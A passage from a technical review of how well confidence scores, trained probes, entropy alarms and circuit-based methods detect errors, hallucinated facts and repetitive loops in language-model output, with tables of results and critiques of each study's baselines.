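However, most of this improvement probably comes from using labels, not from combining scores. The single scores were not corrected for how often the model was right. Neither was the weighted average, because its weights must sum to one and it has no offset. Its ECE for Gemini-2.5-Flash on SimpleQA was 0.42. A fairer comparison would fit a separate logistic regression to each score, using the same labels.

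Good calibration lets a developer calculate a cut-off from costs. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) did this for content moderation. They trained a ridge regression, a linear model with an L2 penalty, on token-probability scores, stated confidence, and flags the language model used to report missing evidence or an unclear policy. The regression's score determines which verdicts go to a human reviewer. They put the cost of a review at about 0.64 times that of a missed error, so if reviewers are always right, a review is worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds 64%. But their cost formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice, which lowers the cut-off to 32%.

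### Why samples combine better than token probabilities

Chauhan and colleagues also trained ensembles on restricted sets of scores. The "text only" set contains scores a developer can compute without token probabilities, most of which are based on agreement between samples. The table shows the ensembles' AUROCs, averaged over the five short-answer datasets.

| Model | Token probabilities: best single | Ensemble | Text only: best single | Ensemble | All scores: best single | Ensemble |
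|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.701 | 0.709 | 0.760 | 0.798 | 0.810 | 0.829 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.661 | 0.662 | 0.774 | 0.798 | 0.799 | 0.845 |
| GPT-4o | 0.783 | 0.787 | 0.768 | 0.795 | 0.788 | 0.817 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.743 | 0.756 | 0.731 | 0.755 | 0.755 | 0.785 |

The text-only ensemble beat the best text-only score in 19 of 20 settings, by 0.028 on average. The token-probability ensemble beat the best token-probability score in only 11, by 0.007 on average.

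Chauhan and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity among the six token-probability scores, and the formulas support that explanation. If an answer has one token, its total, average and lowest probabilities are all equal, and its mean entropy equals its maximum entropy. If, in addition, only two tokens were plausible and the model chose the more likely one, all six scores rank such answers identically. The sampling scores differ more from one another. Exact matching treats "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, an embedding treats them as similar, and an entailment model can detect that one implies the other.

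A simple model shows how much diversity matters. Suppose two scores each separate right from wrong answers by $d$ standard deviations, and the correlation between them within each class is $\rho$. If both are normally distributed, their average has

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{1+\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $d = 1$, each score has an AUROC of 0.76 on its own. Averaging them gives 0.79 if the correlation is 0.5, but only 0.763 if it is 0.95.

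Chauhan and colleagues' results are less favourable to text-only ensembles than their conclusion that these are nearly as effective as full ones. Text-only ensembles average 0.03 below full ensembles, which is more than the typical gain from combining scores at all. They beat the best single score of any kind in only 10 of 20 settings. On OpenR1-Math with Gemini-2.5-Flash, the text-only ensemble scored 0.785 and the full one 0.902, while P(True), a single score that requires token probabilities, reached 0.86.

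For the two GPT models, the token-probability ensemble was about as good as the text-only one and needed no extra answers. But token probabilities were almost useless for Gemini-2.5-Pro on SimpleQA, with a best AUROC of 0.54. Developers also often can't get them. According to *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), most closed models, including GPT-5, do not provide the raw outputs needed to compute token probabilities.

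### Moving to a related dataset

To test transfer, Chauhan and colleagues trained ensembles on one dataset and tested them on another of the same kind, such as a second set of mathematics problems. The best transferred ensemble beat the best single score in 23 of 28 settings, tied in 2 and lost in 3. Its AUROC was never more than 0.03 below that of an ensemble trained on the test dataset itself.

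These shifts are fairly mild. The two long-text datasets use the same prompt, once for rivers and once for edible mushrooms. The study did not test transfer between models or between unlike domains, such as from mathematics to factual questions. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some reason for caution. Its learned estimator did almost as well on news questions when trained on conversational questions (AUROC 0.715) as when trained on news (0.717), but performance dropped more when it was transferred to or from clinical records.

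AUROC also doesn't reveal problems with thresholds. Gemini-2.5-Flash was right on 93% of HotpotQA questions and 31% of SimpleQA questions, so a classifier trained on HotpotQA would probably be far too confident on SimpleQA, even if it ranked the answers well. Chauhan and colleagues report no ECE for transferred ensembles. Bakman and colleagues measured the problem for single scores by choosing thresholds to catch a given share of errors and checking the share actually caught. On Llama's TriviaQA answers, the average gap between the two shares for P(True) was 3.5 percentage points with thresholds set on other TriviaQA questions and 25.5 points with thresholds set on school arithmetic. For semantic entropy, the gap rose only from 3.5 to 7.3 points.

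The most important comparison missing from the ensemble study is with hidden-state probes, which cannot be run on its closed models. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) describes a classifier on hidden states whose AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.83 on six unseen datasets, a loss not much larger than the worst in the ensemble study. Without a test on the same data, it is unclear whether generating ten extra answers per question gives any benefit that a probe would not.

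### Estimating accuracy over a whole domain

An operator may also want to know how often a model is wrong on a certain kind of question, without identifying the individual errors. *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) estimates this error rate from token entropies. At each position in a response, it computes the entropy from the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens. The resulting list of entropies is called an entropy trace.

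Ten statistics describe the trace's distribution: the mean, standard deviation, maximum, five percentiles and two measures of shape. A trace of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.6 has the same mean as five values of 0.4, but a much higher maximum, which may indicate that the model was unsure at a single step. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) also finds that the shape and tail of this distribution carry information beyond the mean. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) learns separate weights for the entropy contributed by the most likely token, the second most likely and so on. It needs at most ten token probabilities per step.

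Memoli Buffa and Del Corro add the total entropy and six scores based on surprisal, for 17 features in all. Several are redundant. For example, average surprisal, perplexity and average token probability always rank responses the same way. Some also depend heavily on response length. For GPT-OSS-20B on the MATH benchmark, total surprisal had an AUROC of 0.91 for detecting wrong answers and average surprisal had 0.41, so longer solutions were evidently more often wrong.

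The main test used only the ten distribution statistics. A random forest learned to predict the probability $\hat P(x)$ that a response $x$ is correct, and the estimated accuracy on a domain $D$ with $n$ responses is the average:

$$\hat A(D) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in D} \hat P(x).$$

The forest was trained on two benchmarks, GSM8K (school arithmetic) and OlympiadBench (competition problems), and then estimated accuracy on eight others. Across nine open models, the average error ranged from 3 to 15 percentage points, and the correlation between estimated and true accuracy ranged from 0.83 to 0.99. All ten benchmarks cover mathematics or science, and one of the eight, GSM-Symbolic, consists of rewritten GSM8K problems, so the domains are less varied than one might expect from the number of benchmarks. Training on two benchmarks also still requires more than a thousand labelled answers.

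The choice of training benchmarks mattered more than the choice of classifier. Training on two benchmarks of medium difficulty, MATH and SciBench, gave errors of 9 to 19 points. The worst pairs contained only hard questions, so the forest was trained on few correct answers and did poorly on easier domains.

A much simpler method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), did at least as well as the random forest. ATC takes one score, uses labelled data to fit a cut-off, and counts the share of new responses on the confident side. With maximum entropy, a theory-inspired score, its median error was 8 points over all training sets, compared with 13 for the random forest. With GSM8K and OlympiadBench as the training sets, both had a median error of 9 points. Maximum entropy was the best of 17 scores tried with ATC, so the comparison somewhat favours ATC.

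### Why averages are easier than single errors

Suppose a model answers 90% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones correctly, and a detector gives every easy answer a 0.9 chance of being right and every hard answer 0.4. These estimates match the model's accuracy in each group, but the detector's AUROC within either group is 0.5 because every answer in the group gets the same score.

Estimating accuracy across a domain requires probabilities that are right on average, but they don't have to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, because averaging cancels errors in opposite directions. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro found these two abilities almost unrelated, with differences in per-answer AUROC explaining less than 10% of the variation in the accuracy error. Averaging can't remove a bias shared by the whole domain. If every probability is 0.1 too high, the estimate will be 10 percentage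 points too high, however many responses are averaged. A change in the prompt or sampling temperature can cause such a bias by shifting entropy without changing accuracy.

Results were much less consistent on real conversations with users. GPT-5.4-Mini graded the responses, and the random forest estimated the average grade for each of 11 categories after training on the other ten. The estimates correlated with the grades at 0.79 to 0.91 for four models. For the other five, correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.54, and none was clearly different from zero.

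In all four successes, categories with higher mean entropy received better grades, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.94. This is the reverse of the pattern on mathematics and doesn't support the usual theory that high entropy marks a bad answer, possibly because creative writing allows many good next words, while a technical question may allow only one. The forest could learn this reversal from the grades, but an untrained entropy score would have ranked the categories backwards.

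## Trained token-level detectors and entropy alarms on long outputs

If two dates in a long biography are wrong, a single score for the whole response doesn't show the reader which two. Other failures affect the rest of the text. For example, a model that starts repeating itself may continue until it reaches its token limit, so an alarm is most useful before the repetition starts. Both problems call for a score at every token, which entropy provides with very little computation. Trained detectors are much better than entropy at finding false names and dates. Entropy separates repetitive responses from normal ones almost perfectly, but it usually raises the alarm hundreds of tokens too late.

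### Labelling false names and dates by web search

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had five open models write long, detailed answers about people, court cases, research and other subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and labelled each name, date, quantity and citation as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. Every token in a labelled span received that span's label. The software discarded spans that did not match the answer word for word, in case Claude had invented them.

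Labelling cost about $0.70 per answer. The main detectors were trained on about 25,000 answers. About 22,000 of these were long, and labelling those cost roughly $15,400. A person who checked 50 spans agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of them. In a second check, the researchers planted 904 errors in 100 texts based on Wikipedia. Claude caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unaltered spans.

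They labelled a span as hallucinated when Claude could not determine whether it was true. A true but obscure date can therefore count as an error, and a detector can score higher by learning to recognise obscure details.

### How the probe learns from spans

The linear probe takes each token's hidden state from a layer 95% of the way through the model and returns a probability $p_i$ that the token belongs to a false span. The score for a span is the highest $p_i$ among its tokens.

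Suppose a model writes that George Eliot was "born in 1820". She was born in 1819, so only the last digits are wrong, but all the tokens in the span have the label "false". The training objective allows for this by combining two penalties:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_i c_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega \sum_s \mathrm{BCE}\bigl(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\bigr).$$

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is $-\log p$ for a false item and $-\log(1-p)$ for a true one. The weight $c_i$ is 10 inside labelled spans and 1 elsewhere, because most tokens in a long answer are ordinary words. If the four tokens of the false span "born in 1820" score 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.80, the first sum adds 8.5 before weighting, mostly from the three low scores. The second adds only 0.22, because it uses only the highest score in the span. During training $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token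 and later concentrates on the highest-scoring token in each span.

The end-to-end version, called the adapted probe here, adds LoRA matrices to every layer below the probe and trains them together with it.

### Results against entropy

The table gives AUROCs. LongFact asks for detailed factual answers, and HealthBench contains medical questions absent from the training data.

| Model and test | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Adapted probe |
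|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, LongFact | 0.742 | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HealthBench | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.938 | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 0.782 | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, LongFact | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, HealthBench | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, TriviaQA | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
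| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

Both probes far outperform the entropy measures on long text, but their lead is less consistent elsewhere. For the smaller model, entropy beats the linear probe on trivia, and semantic entropy narrowly beats it on mathematics. The trivia test is also easier than usual because it includes only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times.

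Entropy probably does worse on long text because it also rises when there are several correct ways to continue. After "George Eliot was born in", a model could correctly write "1819" or "Warwickshire", so both token entropy and semantic entropy rise even if the model knows both facts. This happens less with short trivia questions, which usually have one correct answer.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 names and dates are false, and each detector's threshold is set to flag 10% of the true ones. At the rates measured for the smaller model on LongFact, entropy would flag 29 of the false ones, the linear probe 59 and the adapted probe 68. Each would also flag 90 true ones, so most flags would be wrong even with the best detector.

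The probes' scores may be inflated, because Claude labelled both the training and the test answers. If 16% of each class were mislabelled at random, even a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of only 0.84. The adapted probes score higher than that on long text, which suggests that they also learned some of Claude's labelling biases, such as a bias against obscure details. This evidence is weak, because the 84% agreement with Claude's labels comes from a check of only 50 spans and is uncertain by about ten points either way.

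*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* used the same annotations to compare linear probes with small neural networks. On text by Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the linear probe with a neural network raised the reported AUROC from 0.902 to 0.953, but raised the share of false tokens caught at a 10% false-alarm rate only from 0.689 to 0.702. The second comparison is more reliable, because the paper lists the same number for AUROC and accuracy for every probe, so at least one of those columns is probably wrong. On HealthBench, the neural network had a lower reported AUROC than the linear probe.

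### What training the network adds

The labels from long text account for more of the improvement than the adapters do. On LongFact, the linear probe beats the best untrained score by 0.09 for the smaller model and 0.15 for the larger one, and the adapters add another 0.04. Adapters don't seem to need the full training set. For three other models, adapters trained on only 2,000 of each model's own long answers added between 0.04 and 0.06. Labelling 2,000 answers costs about $1,400.

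Adapters also change the model that writes the text. Without a penalty for this, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the MMLU exam questions fell from 70.9% to 63.4%, and GPT-4.1 chose the adapted model's answers over the original's only 36% of the time. Obeso and colleagues then penalised the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and altered token probabilities. With a suitable weight on this penalty, MMLU accuracy was 71.2%, GPT-4.1 chose the adapted model's answers 53% of the time, and the detector's AUROC was still 0.890. Alternatively, a developer can leave the writing model unchanged and run an adapted copy beside it, but this requires a second pass over the text.

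In an earlier study, *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024), Hron, Culp and colleagues trained models from scratch on structured facts, so they knew exactly which facts each model had seen. They too found that detectors made by retraining all of a model's weights were more accurate than those made by training only a new output layer.

They also concluded that the errors of larger models are harder to detect, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends on how common errors are, although they described it as independent of this. Guessing gives an area equal to the share of errors, so the area tends to fall as a model makes fewer errors, even if the detector ranks outputs equally well. Obeso and colleagues provide better evidence because they used AUROC, which does not depend on how common errors are. Their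 detectors also did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because a small detector lacks the knowledge to recognise some of a large model's correct statements.

Researchers have since applied full fine-tuning to detecting reasoning errors. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to mark wrong tokens in mathematical solutions. Like Lynx, these detectors check text that another model wrote. Four language models labelled the training solutions, and the researchers weighted each model's labels by how closely they matched those of stronger models on a small sample. This weighting raised the labels' F1 score from 60 to 78.

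On wrong solutions from a 500-problem subset of MATH, the smallest detector had an F1 of 63.6, compared with 55.1 for QwQ-32B, a much larger model prompted to find the errors. Increasing the detector to 8 billion parameters raised F1 only to 64.6 but reduced the share of tokens wrongly flagged in correct solutions from 5.2% to 1.3%. On harder olympiad problems, F1 rose from 65.0 to 68.5.

### Other writers and other tasks

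Obeso and colleagues found that a probe's performance depends heavily on the kind of text used to train it. On trivia, linear probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 AUROC below probes trained on trivia. On long answers, trivia-trained probes scored about 0.10 below probes trained on long answers, however many training examples they had. That would put them roughly level with entropy. Srey and colleagues also found that benchmark-trained probes performed about as well as entropy on claims from open-ended writing.

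The choice of model matters less. When an adapted probe built on one model scored text from another, AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on its own model's text. A detector for Mistral did about as well when trained on Llama's labelled answers as on Mistral's own, so developers can reuse expensive labels. These results also suggest that the detectors mostly assess whether a statement is plausible, based on information encoded in their own network, rather than detecting signs of uncertainty in the model that wrote it.

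This knowledge is hard to get by asking the models directly. When the Llama models judged whether sentences from their own long answers contained a hallucination, their AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.68, and fine-tuning them for this task helped little.

The detectors that Min and colleagues trained on mathematics transferred less evenly. The 8-billion-parameter version, trained on GPT-4o-mini's solutions, scored 64.6 on that model's math solutions but 41.4 on Gemini-2.0-Flash's. On two sets of programming problems solved by GPT-4o-mini, it scored 49.4 and 41.3. Adding code to the training data raised these scores to 73.6 and 70.2. Adding Gemini's math solutions only raised the Gemini math score from 41.4 to 42.5, so unfamiliar style is probably not the main reason that score is low.

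### Acting on an alarm

Obeso and colleagues also used an adapted probe to stop Llama-3.3-70B in the middle of an answer and make it abstain. On SimpleQA, its accuracy on attempted questions rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share of questions it attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. The probe prevented most of the wrong answers, which fell from 55% to 9% of all questions, but also more than half of the right ones, which fell from 21% to 10%.

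Repairing the text is a less wasteful response. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used one probe to locate factual claims in answers by Gemma-3-12B and another to judge them. When the second probe flagged a claim, the software prompted the model to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes scored the retractions and corrections, and the researchers used these scores as rewards to train the model further. Each score cost about a ninetieth as much as one from the search-equipped model that had labelled the probes' training data.

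The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of this, 10 percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place, 13 from the repairs themselves, and 35 from inserting the repairs into the answer, which made later errors less likely. With the probes and inserted repairs but no further training, the original model produced roughly 31% fewer hallucinations. All four probes read a frozen model, so they could support this use without adapters.

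### Catching a loop before it starts

Early warning matters more for repetitive loops, which fill the rest of a response, than for errors such as a false date, which can be corrected after the model has written them. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori et al., 2026) tested whether a token-level monitor can warn of a loop before it starts. Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B each answered 3,630 prompts ten times, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. A response counted as degenerate if it fell into a repetitive pattern that lasted until the limit. Claude Sonnet 5 identified these responses and marked the first token of the first loop, called the onset, and people checked its verdicts for the test data. On the main test prompts, 3% to 9% of responses were degenerate, depending on the model.

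Each monitor used the lowest threshold at which no more than 5% of healthy validation responses triggered any alarm, and this threshold stayed the same during testing. The 5% limit is strict because every token is another chance for a false alarm. To stay within it, a monitor that raised alarms at random could flag only about one token in 10,000.

De Negri and colleagues then compared the first alarm with the onset of the loop. The early-warning rate is the share of detected loops in which the alarm came first. The lead is the median number of tokens from onset to alarm, and is negative when the alarm comes first. If a loop starts at token 900, an alarm at token 750 has a lead of −150 and leaves time to intervene, while an alarm at token 1,400 has a lead of +500.

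The entropy monitor works in the opposite direction from the one for false names. A model in a loop becomes very sure of the next token, so low entropy raises the alarm. The score averages token entropy over the last $S$ tokens:

$$s_t = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=t-S+1}^{t} H_j}.$$

An average entropy of 0.5 gives a score of 0.67, and an average of 0.02 gives 0.98.

| Monitor | AUROC: Apertus | Llama | Mistral | Early-warning rate: Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
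|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.8901 | 0.8810 | 0.9026 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Length rule | 0.9990 | 0.9988 | 0.9995 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Windowed entropy | 0.9971 | 0.9655 | 0.9928 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Linear probe | 0.9994 | 0.9986 | 0.9916 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Adapted probe, same layer | 0.9991 | 0.9980 | 0.9942 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.31 |

Windowed entropy gives early warning less often than random alarms do. Its median alarm came 536 tokens after the onset for Apertus, 964 for Llama and 496 for Mistral. The linear probe's median alarm came 172 tokens before the onset for Apertus and 137 before for Llama, but 108 after for Mistral.

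Part of the entropy alarm's delay comes from averaging. Suppose entropy drops from 0.5 to 0.02 when a loop begins, and the alarm fires when the average reaches 0.1. With a window of 512 tokens, the size chosen for Apertus and Mistral, the average takes 427 tokens to get there. Shorter windows react faster but are useless at this budget, because healthy text also contains short stretches of near-certainty, which force a stricter threshold.

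The definition of the onset also puts entropy at a disadvantage, because the first pass through a loop is not yet a repetition. But this can't explain the whole delay, because a simple rule that counts repeated phrases fired 187 tokens after the onset for Apertus and 156 for Mistral, much sooner than the entropy alarm.

### Why a length rule can top the AUROC table

The length rule gives a score of 1 to the last token of any response that reaches the 4,096-token limit, and 0 to every other token. It has the highest AUROC of any monitor for Llama and Mistral, but it can only raise an alarm once the response is over.

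To compute AUROC, De Negri and colleagues scored each response by its highest token score. Every degenerate response reaches the limit and gets a 1. If a share $f$ of healthy responses also reach it, these tie with the degenerate ones and count as half a win, so

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{f}{2}.$$

For Apertus, about 0.2% of healthy responses reached the token limit, which gives length alone an AUROC of 0.999. Length also explains why random scores reach about 0.89. If each token gets an independent random score, the highest score in a 4,096-token response exceeds the highest in a 500-token response with probability 4,096/4,596, or about 0.89.

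AUROC computed this way doesn't depend on when a monitor fires, so it can't show whether the monitor leaves time to act. De Negri and colleagues demonstrated this by shuffling each probe's token scores within every response. The AUROC stayed the same, but the early-warning rate rose to about 0.95 because high scores from inside the loops now appeared near the start. When they kept only the highest score in each response, the AUROC again stayed the same, but the early-warning rate fell to 0.02 or less. AUROC is still a fair measure for sorting finished responses.

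### How reliable the early warnings are

Adapters contribute less to early warning than the increase in flagged tokens just before a loop suggests. For Apertus, they raised the share of tokens flagged in the 256 before the onset from 19% to 52%, but they also raised the share flagged earlier than that from 6% to 35%. Most loops that received an early alarm would have received one from the linear probe anyway.

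Length may also explain some of the probes' success. For Apertus and Llama, loops typically begin after most healthy responses have ended, so a probe can do better by flagging long responses. For Llama, the adapted probes flagged healthy responses just as often once those responses were long enough.

When the allowed false-alarm rate was cut from 5% to 1%, the linear probe's early-warning rate fell to 0.43 for Apertus, 0.18 for Llama and 0.08 for Mistral, and its median alarm came after the onset for all three. The rates were similarly low at the 5% setting on programming and medical prompts from sources absent from the training data (0.46, 0.20 and 0.12). However, the same thresholds produced false alarms on only 0.3% of healthy responses there, so they were much stricter than intended, and the low rates don't necessarily show poor transfer. Recalibrating the threshold on a few hundred healthy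 responses from the new source might recover some of the loss, and would need no labelled loops.

### Where entropy works and where it fails

Entropy falls when a model starts repeating itself, because a loop makes the next token predictable whatever the text is about. It works well for recognising loops after the fact, but counting repeated phrases catches them sooner and does not require token probabilities. Entropy helps detect false names and dates only when the model is unsure of them, and even then that uncertainty can be hard to distinguish from the entropy caused by the many ways to continue a sentence.

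A monitor with one alarm for high entropy and another for low entropy would miss a false date stated confidently. The date's entropy is too low to trigger the first alarm, and it has too few tokens to shift the average over several hundred tokens that triggers the second. The trained probes can catch such a date because their labels depend on whether web sources support it, not on the model's confidence.

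## Reading errors from the structure of a model's computation

A trained probe can flag a false date, but its score doesn't show what went wrong inside the model. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov et al., 2026) aims to detect errors and help explain them with one measurement. Its method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), maps how parts of the model influence one another as it completes a step of a written solution, then predicts from the map's structure whether the step is wrong. The theory is that a model solves such problems by running something like an algorithm on internal circuits, so failed and successful runs should leave different traces. CRV clearly beat the probes and untrained scores in the study, but it transferred poorly between tasks, and the comparison has several weaknesses.

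### From one arithmetic step to a graph

Zhao and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to evaluate (7 × ((5 + 9) + 7)). The model correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 7 by 14 to get 98 instead of first adding the 7 inside the brackets. CRV scores this second step separately, using the model's internal state at the step's last token.

Each layer of a language model has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP then transforms each token's vector. The MLP's activations are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many unrelated computations. CRV therefore replaces every MLP with a transcoder, a wider network trained to give the same output for the same input $h$:

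$$f = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(h) \approx W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The vector $f$ has 131,072 entries, called transcoder features, and TopK sets all but the 128 largest to zero. Because so few features are active at once, a feature often has a recognisable meaning. In the example, one feature in the last layer is strongly associated with multiplication.

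An attribution graph connects these features. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active transcoder features and the most probable next tokens. Each edge measures how much one node contributes to another. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, a follow-up that applies the method to computer code, give the weight of the edge from node $i$ to node $j$ as

$$w_{ij} = a_i\, v_{\text{in},j}^{\top} J_{ij}\, v_{\text{out},i}.$$

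Here $a_i$ is the activation of node $i$, $v_{\text{out},i}$ is the direction it writes to, and $v_{\text{in},j}$ is the direction node $j$ reads from. The matrix $J_{ij}$ describes how the layers in between carry the signal, with attention held fixed. If a feature has an activation of 3.0 and each unit of activation adds 0.4 to the input of a later feature, the edge between them has a weight of 1.2. The software works backwards from the output and keeps only the nodes and edges that account for about 80% of the total influence.

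Transcoders imitate MLPs imperfectly, so the graph also needs error nodes for whatever they fail to reproduce. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) found in a ten-sample test that removing the error nodes raised the divergence between the graph's output and the real model's from 0.0014 to 46.96.

### Hand-made statistics on learned parts

CRV summarises each graph with three groups of statistics. Global statistics include the number of active features, the probability of the most likely next token and the entropy. Node statistics describe how strongly features are active, how much they influence the output and which layers they are in. Topological statistics describe the connections and include density, the share of possible edges that are present. A graph with 50 nodes has 50 × 49 = 2,450 possible directed edges, so 245 edges give a density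 of 0.10.

CRV combines theory and learning. Researchers designed its statistics by hand, and some reflect a specific hypothesis. For example, a long path from the question's tokens to the output might mean that the model is ignoring the question. The learned parts are the nodes, which come from transcoders trained on 10 billion tokens of text, and the classifier, which uses correctness labels to learn how much each statistic counts. The classifier uses gradient boosting, which adds small decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. Its inputs also include two untrained signals, entropy and token probability.

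### Results on three tasks

Zhao and colleagues tested CRV on Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K's school word problems. The table gives AUROCs for detecting wrong steps.

| Task | Steps labelled wrong | CRV | Best untrained score | Linear probe | Neural probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 0.2% | 0.759 | 0.588 (top token probability) | 0.529 | 0.536 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.925 | 0.765 (energy) | 0.542 | 0.544 |
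| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.702 | 0.626 (energy) | 0.559 | 0.560 |

These are large differences, but errors are so rare that even the arithmetic detector would raise many false alarms. With a threshold that catches 95% of errors, it flags 37% of correct steps. Out of 1,000 steps, it would catch about 11 of the 12 errors and flag about 366 correct steps. On GSM8K and Boolean logic, the false-positive rate at the same setting is close to 80%.

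The connections contribute less than the method's name suggests. On arithmetic, removing the topological statistics lowered AUROC from 0.925 to 0.909, compared with 0.896 when the global statistics were removed and 0.883 when the node statistics were removed. The groups overlap, so these drops may understate the information in each. Still, some node statistics, such as the highest activation, don't require a graph. Zhao and colleagues did not test a classifier trained only on transcoder activations, so it is unclear whether building the graph is worth the effort.

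They did build graphs at the last token before the step begins. On arithmetic, these graphs predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.925 for graphs built after the step. On GSM8K, the two were nearly equal (0.703 and 0.702). Much of what CRV detects is therefore present before the model has written the faulty step. This could be a plan that is already wrong, or just a sign that the next step is hard. This result fits poorly with the idea that CRV mainly detects the trace of a completed computation that failed.

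### How strong the comparison is

The probes are suspiciously weak. Zhao and colleagues used the step's average hidden state, which did slightly better than the last token's. A search over layers chose layer 0 for both Boolean logic and GSM8K, but layer 0 contains only the token embeddings, before the model has done any computation. On arithmetic, the probes stayed near 0.54 while the energy score reached 0.765 using information from the final hidden state, so the probes evidently missed an available signal.

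The choice of classifier does not explain CRV's lead. Logistic regression on the graph statistics scored 0.764 on Boolean logic, 0.895 on arithmetic and 0.738 on GSM8K, far above the same kind of classifier on hidden states. Logistic regression on the graph statistics also beat gradient boosting on two of the three tasks.

The untrained scores were also at a disadvantage because they used only the token probabilities at the step's last token, which describe what the model will write next. If the model was unsure whether to write "98", that uncertainty appeared one or more tokens earlier. A score covering the whole step, such as its total surprisal, would have been a fairer baseline.

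Another missing baseline is the position of the step. Zhao and colleagues discarded everything after the first error in a solution, because it is unclear how to label a valid calculation based on a wrong number. The labelled error is therefore always the last step kept from that solution, and a baseline that scored later steps as more suspect would always rank it first among them. CRV can probably detect position too. Each token can add up to 128 active features in each of 32 layers, so the total number of active features should grow almost in proportion to the length of the text. Zhao and colleagues highlight this total as one of the statistics that separate right from wrong steps on GSM8K. CRV kept its lead when they compared arithmetic problems with the same number of operators, but this doesn't control for position within a solution.

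In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil and Belkhiter (2026) tested probes on reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. At both sizes, no single probe located the failing step more accurately than a rule based only on the length of the solution.

The labels are also a problem. For the two synthetic tasks, Zhao and colleagues kept a step only if a language-model judge and a program agreed on its label. They acknowledge that this tends to remove ambiguous errors, and the effect seems large. The model's accuracy on the 40,000 arithmetic expressions implies about 9,250 wrong final answers, but the dataset contains only about 1,900 wrong steps. CRV may therefore have been tested mostly on errors that are easy to recognise.

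GSM8K has the opposite problem. The model got 319 of the 1,319 problems wrong, but the judge marked about 577 steps as errors, at most one per solution. More than 40% of the labelled errors must therefore come from solutions that reached the right answer. Some may be real mistakes that the model later corrected, but others are probably false alarms by the judge. If these false alarms are unrelated to CRV's scores, CRV may be better at detecting errors on GSM8K than it appears from the reported results.

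The Boolean result is more reliable than its 0.2% error rate suggests. The test set contains only about 50 wrong steps, so the AUROC of 0.759 has a standard error of roughly 0.04, but this is small enough to place CRV well above the best baseline.

These results all come from one 8-billion-parameter model. Training the transcoders took 32 H200 chips, and CRV needs a new graph for every step. Zhao and colleagues present CRV as a scientific instrument that takes too much compute for routine checks of a model's reasoning.

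### Transfer between tasks

If failed computations had a general structure, a classifier trained to detect errors on one task should also detect them on another. The table shows the AUROC for each combination of training and test task.

| Tested on | Trained on Boolean | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on all three | Best untrained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 0.759 | 0.616 | 0.458 | 0.652 | 0.588 |
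| Arithmetic | 0.696 | 0.925 | 0.551 | 0.905 | 0.765 |
| GSM8K | 0.444 | 0.570 | 0.702 | 0.706 | 0.626 |

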